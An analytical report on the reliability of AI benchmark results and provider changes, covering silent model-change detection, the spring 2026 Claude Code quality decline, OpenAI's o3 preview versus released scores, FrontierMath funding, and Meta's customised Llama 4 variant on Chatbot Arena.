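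To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of further training on one example, or the removal of about one in a thousand of a model's weights. Its overall accuracy was 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the margins of error overlap, so the new method may not be more accurate. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. A third method, which compares longer written responses, would cost $146 and scored 0.670.

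The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. The researchers tried the models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that responded, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with downloadable weights, which people might expect to be the most stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. They could not confirm most of the 37. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

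### Detection from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. At a temperature of 0 a model should always choose its most likely next token, so a short prompt normally gets the same first word every time. For a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny amounts of noise determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

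The monitor first sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each of the remaining prompts 50 times to record how the model normally answers. At each later check, it sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with that record.

Checking five prompts instead of one greatly reduces false alarms. If an unchanged model picks each of two tied words half the time, three answers to the same prompt will agree by chance in one check out of four. All five prompts will show such agreement in only about one check in a thousand. Hourly checks would still produce about nine false alarms a year. In their live test, the researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

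Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, with an accuracy of 0.90. The best earlier text-only method cost $67, about thirty times as much, and reached 0.88. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper for the endpoints that support it.

The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. This is far higher than 23%, but the two figures come from different samples. The newer study left out any endpoint with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which would have excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some leading models are also getting harder to monitor with this method. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word of output was not visible. It works best at the lowest temperature, a setting that Anthropic has removed from its newer models and Google deprecated in July 2026.

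In the live test, eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. A public announcement by the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others affected `DeepSeek-V3-0324`, another name with a date in it, at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same name to DeepSeek-V3.1 that month, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar.

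Neither method can show whether a model got better or worse. No continuation of the letter "x" is correct, and the probabilities after it could shift a lot whether the model got better at coding, got worse, or didn't change in any way a user would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes from the first study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to words.

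A clean result does not rule out every change. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first word. A company can also change a product built around a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026, and a monitor that queries the model directly would not detect it.

Showing that a change was an improvement requires a proper benchmark run before and after it. The old version may be gone by the time a monitor detects the change, so the earlier results must already exist. The DailyBench project tried to collect such results by running a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

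## Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got worse for many of its users in March and April 2026 while the models behind it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the tool. According to the company, the problem did not affect programs that called the models directly through its API.

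With each request, Claude Code sends the API a model name, a reasoning effort level, the conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The three changes affected all of these except the model name.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April (22 April for some subscribers) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
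| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Effort, memory and length

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with high effort as the default in Claude Code. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay, so the company made it the default on 4 March. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored high effort on 7 April and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

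Some Claude Code users got the high effort default back later than 7 April. In Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the entry for that date covers only Team and Enterprise customers and people who paid through an API key or a cloud company. Pro and Max subscribers who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got high effort back on 22 April, with the version described in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, a copy of the release notes. For them, the lower default lasted seven weeks instead of five and ended two days after 20 April, the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three problems.

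Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, because a shorter conversation is cheaper and faster to resume. The deletion should have happened once, but the bug repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user returned and sent five messages, Claude should have had its reasoning from the first four when it answered the fifth, but it had only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes that the repeated deletions also used up customers' allowances faster.

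Anthropic added the length limit to the prompt on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no decline. During its investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not name that evaluation or say whether the drop was in percentage points.

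### What customers could have known

Anthropic announced the effort change. The changelog entry for 4 March describes medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explains how to change it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that users had also seen a dialog that let them opt out. One person replied that he had missed the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

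The changelog entries for 26 March, 10 April and 16 April do not mention the deleted reasoning, its repair or the length limit. These were silent updates until Anthropic's report gave their dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who thought it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one.

Many customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some also felt the company had first blamed them for the problems. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. It denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Cutting effort saves both computing power and time, so both explanations for that change could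 be true.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problem

Anthropic's evaluations did detect the effect of lower effort. The company saw a small loss and misjudged how much its customers would mind.

The bug was harder to catch because it appeared only after an hour's pause. A typical benchmark run gives the model a task in a new session and lets it work without a break, so the deletion never starts. In real use, however, people return to old sessions. Willison (2026), in a short post about the report, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also hid the bug, and one of them did so even when staff tested public versions of the tool. Once the company began looking for the cause, it took more than a week to find it.

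The length limit passed the evaluations because they were too narrow. A 3-point drop is also hard to detect without a large test. If a model solves about half its tasks, two independent runs need more than 2,000 tasks each for a 3-point gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

The changes overlapped, which made the pattern more confusing. Suppose two people used Opus 4.6 throughout. One had a Max subscription and default settings, and noticed weaker results from early March. The other had manually set effort to high, so saw no change until 26 March, when Claude began to lose track of work in sessions left open over lunch. That stopped on 10 April, but on 16 April both people started to get clipped answers. On a forum, they would have reported different symptoms with different starting dates, which looks like a general decline with no single cause.

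This sort of fault is also hard to see in an average. If the bug cut the success rate from 60% to 40% in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

### Product scores and model scores

A tester using Claude Code would have measured something different at each date, while one calling Opus 4.6 directly would have measured the same thing every time. The table assumes a Max subscriber who accepted the defaults, and a program that requested Opus 4.6 without specifying an effort level. That request ran at high effort, which is the API default according to *Opus 4.6 Dropped. The Benchmarks Are the Least Interesting Part*.

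| Date of test | Through Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, high effort | Opus 4.6, high effort |
| Late March | Opus 4.6, medium effort, reasoning lost in resumed sessions | Opus 4.6, high effort |
| Early May | Opus 4.7, xhigh effort | Opus 4.6, high effort |
| End of May | Opus 4.8, high effort | Opus 4.6, high effort |

The xhigh level, which is between high and the maximum, was new in April. Anthropic made it the default for Opus 4.7, then made Opus 4.8 the default model in the week of 25 May.

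Suppose Opus 4.6 solves 60% of a set of tasks at high effort and 56% at medium, and Opus 4.7 solves 63% at high and 66% at xhigh. A tester using the product records 60% in February, 56% in late March and 66% in early May. Of the 10-point gain from March to May, only 3 points come from the new model at equal effort, while 4 come from undoing the March change and 3 from the extra effort. The low March baseline therefore exaggerates Anthropic's progress in May. It also makes any rival compared with Claude Code in March look better than it should.

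The API tester records 60 each time and correctly finds no change in Opus 4.6, as log-probability tracking would have. A customer who works in Claude Code all day still needs scores measured in that product, because they experienced the drop to 56.

The boundary between product and API is easy to get wrong. The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, so an evaluator could write a program and still get the altered behaviour. Claude Code users with an API key also had the medium default until 7 April. Even direct API calls have defaults that vary by model. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists that model's default effort as medium. A tester who wants comparable scores has to set the effort level explicitly and record it.

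A product's score may reflect more than one model. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ found that Claude Code handed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this. With the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety classifiers sent some prompts to Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

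### Outside measurements of the decline

The best evidence that Claude Code got worse is Anthropic's own report. Several outside measurements circulated in April, but they either covered too few tasks or did not compare the same tasks before and after the changes.

The most dramatic claim of a decline came from BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench. It announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a hallucination test and said this proved the model had been secretly downgraded. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reported computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabricated answer. If the scoring was the same throughout, the 24 added tasks averaged about 64%, so they were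 harder. Both runs took place in April, about a week apart, so they could not have tested a change made on 4 March.

Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching code towards editing it straight away. The number of files it read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. She also estimated that the depth of its reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. The sessions recorded ordinary work, so the tasks differed from month to month.

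The 67% figure has another problem, because Anthropic made the first of its three changes only in March. Cherny pointed to two changes in February: Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning, which also kept it out of the saved files. Someone analyzing those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Hidden reasoning doesn't explain the fall in file reads, though, which the saved files still recorded.

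Adaptive thinking may have caused some of the complaints. After reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort. But on the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. Anthropic's three changes may therefore not explain everything users noticed.

Nolan also reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the article doesn't describe the tasks or give the dates. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Nolan presents this as a sign of the recent decline, but Veracode compared three models rather than one product at two dates, and their rates differ by at most two percentage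 points.

Daily trackers are a better design. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one from Marginlab, which runs Claude Code every day on a selected part of SWE-Bench Pro, always with the newest version of the tool and Anthropic's top model. But with about 50 tasks a day, a daily score near 50% has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Pooling a week of results reduces that to about 5 points, which is still too coarse to detect the effect of the length limit. A test of short, uninterrupted tasks would also miss the bug.

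Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports a pass rate of about 54% on the same benchmark in the Opus 4.6 period and 65% after the release of Opus 4.7. Brown attributes the 11-point rise to the model. But Claude Code's default effort setting rose at the same time, and may account for some of the gain unless the tracker held it fixed. The rate later fell to 52%, which Brown calls a real decline, but the post gives no comparison across the March changes. Brown sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits if customers worry about such declines.

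### Complaints about OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its competing coding tool, in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause. The team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and removed that hardware. A separate bug had made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also reran its evaluations on successive versions of the tool and on two months of prompt changes, and found no decline in either.

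Some of the change came from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, the tool replaces it with a summary, and accuracy falls each time this happens. A growing share of sessions relied on these summaries. Customers were also connecting more outside tools, which OpenAI advised them to keep to a minimum. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to do this for only "a larger share" of its staff.

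OpenAI's later incidents are less well documented or less similar. In June 2026 OpenAI found that its fraud checks had wrongly restricted some Codex accounts, but it saw no broader degradation. A closer parallel came on 22 May, when the deepest reasoning option disappeared from ChatGPT's web interface without an announcement, according to aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints*. Anyone who had recorded a score at that setting could no longer repeat the test there. Complaints about Codex on the same day remain unconfirmed.

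## OpenAI's o3: the announced model and the released one

OpenAI announced test scores for o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released a different model under the same name on 16 April 2025. Outside testers got much lower scores from the released model on the two tests that had drawn the most attention. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's GPT-4 team changed models or products that people were already using, whereas OpenAI changed o3 before the public had access.

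At the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and "full o3 shortly after that" (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). Customers therefore had good reason to expect the released model to be the one in the charts.

### Two sets of ARC-AGI scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and keeps 100 "semi-private" puzzles for checking hosted models.

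| Model | Setting | Correct on the 100 semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model | High effort | 32% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |

ARC Prize published the preview's scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the released model's in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's successor, notes that the preview was the first model to pass the nominal human baseline. The released model scored well below that baseline.

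The labels made the two sets of scores easy to confuse. In OpenAI's December chart, the preview's "low" and "high" settings differed in the number of separate attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize's token counts average about 56,000 per attempt at both settings, so the extra computing power went into more attempts, not longer ones. In April, "low" and "medium" were levels of reasoning effort. Someone looking up the score for "o3 low" could find either 75.7% (December) or 41% (April).

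### Compute, tuning and practice

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. ARC Prize lists four further differences:

- The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepts images.
- OpenAI does not offer customers as much computing power per question as the preview used.
- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other products.
- OpenAI trained the preview on ARC-AGI puzzles, but did not directly train the released model on them.

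Only the effect of compute can be estimated, and only in part. Cutting the preview from 1,024 samples to six lowered its score by 12 points, but it still scored 23 points higher than the released model at medium effort. Outsiders can't tell how much of that 23-point gap came from the remaining difference in compute, how much from the product tuning and how much from the practice.

ARC Prize has given two descriptions of the data OpenAI trained on. In December it wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of 400 puzzles. In April it referred to 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could also include the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The December wording is more specific and probably more reliable. Neither description implies that OpenAI had trained on the 100 semi-private puzzles.

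Developers are free to use a training set for training, so this was not contamination, but practising on the test task gave the preview an advantage over models that had not done so. The size of the advantage is unknown because ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training. The preview scored 4 to 7 points higher on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the public puzzles have generally been easier than the hidden ones.

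OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said at the release that the company had optimised o3 for speed and real-world use, which might change its benchmark results. Zhou still considered it "a much better model", according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. This is a fair defence of the product, since few customers would pay for 1,024 attempts at every question, but OpenAI could have given the two models different names.

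### The price of a model nobody could buy

OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. The first estimate for the six-sample setting was about $20 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and the estimate rose to $200. Ord (2025) had argued that o3's cost made its scores less impressive. People had replied that the price would soon fall, but he pointed out that it had gone up tenfold. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate dropped to $26.

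The cost estimate affected the runs' standing, although the runs had not changed. ARC Prize had put the six-sample result first on a leaderboard with a $10,000 spending limit. At $200 per puzzle, the 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000.

OpenAI later used the preview as a baseline for efficiency, saying that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 390 times lower cost (reported in The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*). This ratio is consistent with about $12 per puzzle for GPT-5.2 Pro and $4,560 for the 1,024-sample preview, which is ARC Prize's latest estimate. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper had put the same run at $20,000 per puzzle, which would make the cost reduction about 1,700-fold.

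### Missing answers

The table of scores has no high-effort result for the released o3. ARC Prize tested the model at that setting, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and the rest mostly timed out or failed. Of the 37 answers, 82% were correct, which looks close to the preview's performance.

The overall score depends on the puzzles that did not come back:

*overall score = p · a + (1 − p) · b*

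Here *p* is the share of puzzles with an answer (0.37), *a* is the accuracy on those puzzles (0.82), and *b* is the unknown accuracy the model would have had on the rest. The overall score is 30% if *b* is 0 and 93% if *b* is 1. Reporting 82% assumes the missing puzzles were as easy for the model as the others.

ARC Prize doubted this because answers that arrived early were correct more often than those that arrived late, and because weaker settings were less likely to solve the puzzles that high effort left unanswered. It therefore kept the high-effort runs off its leaderboard and described the partial results as an upper bound at best.

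Publishing the high-effort results could also have reversed a ranking. The smaller o4-mini answered 29 puzzles at high effort and got 89% of them right, which would have put it ahead of o3. At medium effort, where o3 returned nearly all of its answers, o3 led by 53% to 42%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o4-mini's 18% accuracy at high effort came from two correct answers out of 11.

The medium-effort score has a milder form of the same problem. Seven of o3's 100 answers were missing, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still about 16 points below the preview's lower result. However, OpenAI's release charts used high effort, so ARC Prize's best official score for o3 comes from a weaker setting than the one OpenAI advertised.

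Counting missing answers as wrong can badly understate a model's ability when many answers are missing. In July 2025 Epoch AI scored Grok 4 at 2% on 48 very difficult mathematics problems, which is one correct answer. Eight of the 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts, so a complete run could in principle have reached 19%. Epoch AI used a better method for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose host also had a high error rate. It drew 100 problems at random and retried each until the model finished. The smaller sample gives a wider margin of error, but it doesn't favour easy problems.

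### 25% and 10% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. At the December announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that every model then available scored below 2%, and that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI reported that the released o3 scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more compute, or a different set of problems. The change of model between announcement and release is another possible cause.

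| What differed | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview | Released o3 |
| Compute | "Aggressive" | Probably capped at about 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Harness | OpenAI's internal one | Epoch AI's own, with Python |
| Test | 180 problems | 290 problems |

The token figure is an inference from Epoch AI's changelog, which records a tenfold increase in November 2025, to a limit of 1,000,000.

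The larger test can't explain the whole gap unless many of the original problems were dropped or changed. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 additions, it would still have scored 15.5%. Even in that extreme case, more than 5 of the 15 missing points would have another cause. If the added problems were about as hard as the old ones, the change in the test explains almost none of the gap.

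OpenAI's results for o3-mini suggest that harness and compute matter a great deal. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, o3-mini at high effort scored 32% with a Python tool. But Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch AI's April ranking put o3-mini below o4-mini, which scored 15 to 19%. The two results for o3-mini, which was already public, therefore differ by at least 13 points. A gap this large can evidently arise without a change of model between announcement and release, so the gap for o3 is poor evidence that the released model was worse at mathematics.

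The best reply to the criticism of OpenAI is that its December results also included a lower figure for o3, which matched Epoch AI's finding, according to the report BusinessGhana carried. If the preview scored about 10% under ordinary settings, the released model may have been just as good, with the preview's extra 15 points coming from the aggressive settings.

OpenAI had therefore disclosed the lower result, and Chen had mentioned the special settings aloud. But headlines compared o3's 25% with 2% for every other model. If the 2% came from ordinary settings, the like-for-like gain was about 8 points instead of 23, which was still a fivefold improvement. The month o3 was released, Meta faced a related complaint about an experimental version of Llama 4.

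### OpenAI's access to the problems

FrontierMath's value depended on its problems being new to the models, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a held-out set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The first public acknowledgement was a footnote in the fifth update of the FrontierMath paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

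In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised for the lack of openness and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. He described the held-out set as a way to verify results independently, but it was not yet finished. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

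Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messages about the held-out set muddled. He objected that OpenAI would receive even the held-out questions, though not their solutions, so Epoch AI could not test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right that this weakens the safeguard, since a company with the questions could have someone solve them or practise on similar ones. The objection matters most before the first test, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the provider's servers, and they are then no longer secret from the provider.

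All this shows that OpenAI could have prepared for the test, but not that it did. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3, which would also rule out using FrontierMath scores to choose between versions. Outsiders can't check that statement or the verbal agreement.

The fall from 25% to 10% is not evidence of cheating either. OpenAI could see the solutions to at least 240 of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's test, so the lower score also came mostly from problems whose solutions it had access to. Comparing o3's accuracy on the 50 held-out problems with its accuracy on the rest would be more informative, though even that could detect only a large effect. A model with a true success rate of 10% would solve five of the 50 on average, but could easily solve two or eight by chance.

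### One name at two dates

The shape of a chart of AI progress depends on whether it shows the announced o3 or the released one. The table compares the gain up to o3 with the gain from o3 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The gain up to o3 is measured from o1's 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and from the best earlier models' 2% on FrontierMath.

| Test and version of o3 | Date plotted | Score | Gain up to o3 | Gain from o3 to GPT-5.2 |
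|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, preview | December 2024 | 87.5% | 55.5 points | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-1, released | April 2025 | 53% | 21 points | 37.5 points |
| FrontierMath, preview | December 2024 | 25% | 23 points | 15 points |
| FrontierMath, released | April 2025 | 10% | 8 points | 30 points |

With the preview, ARC-AGI-1 scores jump sharply and then barely rise for a year, partly because they can't exceed 100%. With the released model, they rise steadily by about 5 points a month both before and after o3. On FrontierMath, progress slows after o3 if the preview is used but speeds up if the released model is used. Part of that speedup may come from a difference in harness, because Epoch AI reported the released o3's 10% and OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's 40.3%.

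A careless chart could combine the highest score recorded for "o3" with the release date of "o3" and show 87.5% in April 2025, when no model on sale under that name had come close to that score in ARC Prize's official results.

A chart of what a leading laboratory could achieve with almost no limit on spending should show the preview in December, while a chart of what customers could use should show the released model in April. In both cases, the point should be labeled with the version and compute level.

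The FrontierMath test also changed on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). All the models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed similar. Such errors can lower a score. On one public problem, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the official answer was to the question its author had intended. Claude Fable 5's 87% on the main set of corrected problems therefore can't be compared directly with either of o3's scores.

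### Restricted models and expensive runs in 2026

Published results still sometimes describe a model that the public can't use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing in late March 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June, researchers had compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities and found a big jump in exploiting software flaws. The public version of the Mythos model is Claude Fable 5. The separate names make the results easier to tell apart than o3's were, but a reader could still credit Fable 5 with abilities measured on Mythos Preview.

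In other cases the model is available, but a run like the published one costs more than most people can afford. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness for about $26,000 and 99.9% in a second harness for about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The gap was far larger at low effort, where the model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the second. ARC Prize now reports both results and names the harness used for each. It also publishes its testing code, but both scores come from its semi-private games, so outsiders can repeat the procedure only on the public ones.

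ARC Prize also treats previews more cautiously than it did in 2024. In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it describes results marked "preview" as unofficial. One entry has a provisional cost based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro, and ARC Prize plans to retest that model once it is released.

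## Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a score from a version that the public could not download. The score came from Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena and now called Arena), a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. At the end of the month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. They argued that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. The site disputed much of this.

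### How votes become scores

A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calls this a battle. To turn millions of battles into one list, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rate players in sports and online games. The method gives each AI model a single score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. If models A and B have the scores *a* and *b*, then

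*probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))*

Suppose A has 1,400 points and B has 1,300. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56 of their battles, or 64%. With a 10-point lead, A would win 51.4%.

The site works backwards from the votes to the scores. As Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe the calculation, it looks for the scores that make this total as large as possible:

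*total = Σ w · log p*

For each battle, *p* is the probability the formula gives to the actual result, and *w* is 1 divided by the probability the site picks that pair of models. The weights keep a pair from counting for more just because the site shows it more often. Only differences between scores affect the total, so adding 50 points to every model's score would fit the votes equally well.

Haghtalab and colleagues object that a single score per model can hide large differences in taste. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Model f comes last on the leaderboard because it loses 60% of its battles, although 40% of users like it best. A different population, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, can produce the same votes and the same leaderboard.

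### Two models called Maverick

In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, praised the model's value for money, and mentioned "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, according to the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

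The downloadable version was a different model. It placed 32nd after Chatbot Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* reports that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta had disclosed the difference, though not clearly. The site listed the model as `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, and a chart at the launch described that version as "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this was one optimised for chat. But a reader of the announcement could easily have thought that the released model had scored 1417.

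LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

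Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun criticized Meta's AI work in general, but his account matches the public record on this point.

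The released Maverick was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking when Maverick was released, on an index that combines many benchmarks. As with o3, the better-known score came from a version that was not released to the public.

### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Because the site removed private models from the data it released, they also collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025. They asked each model in these battles who it was, which made the site discard the vote. They identified 64 private models, including 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, which brought its total to 43.

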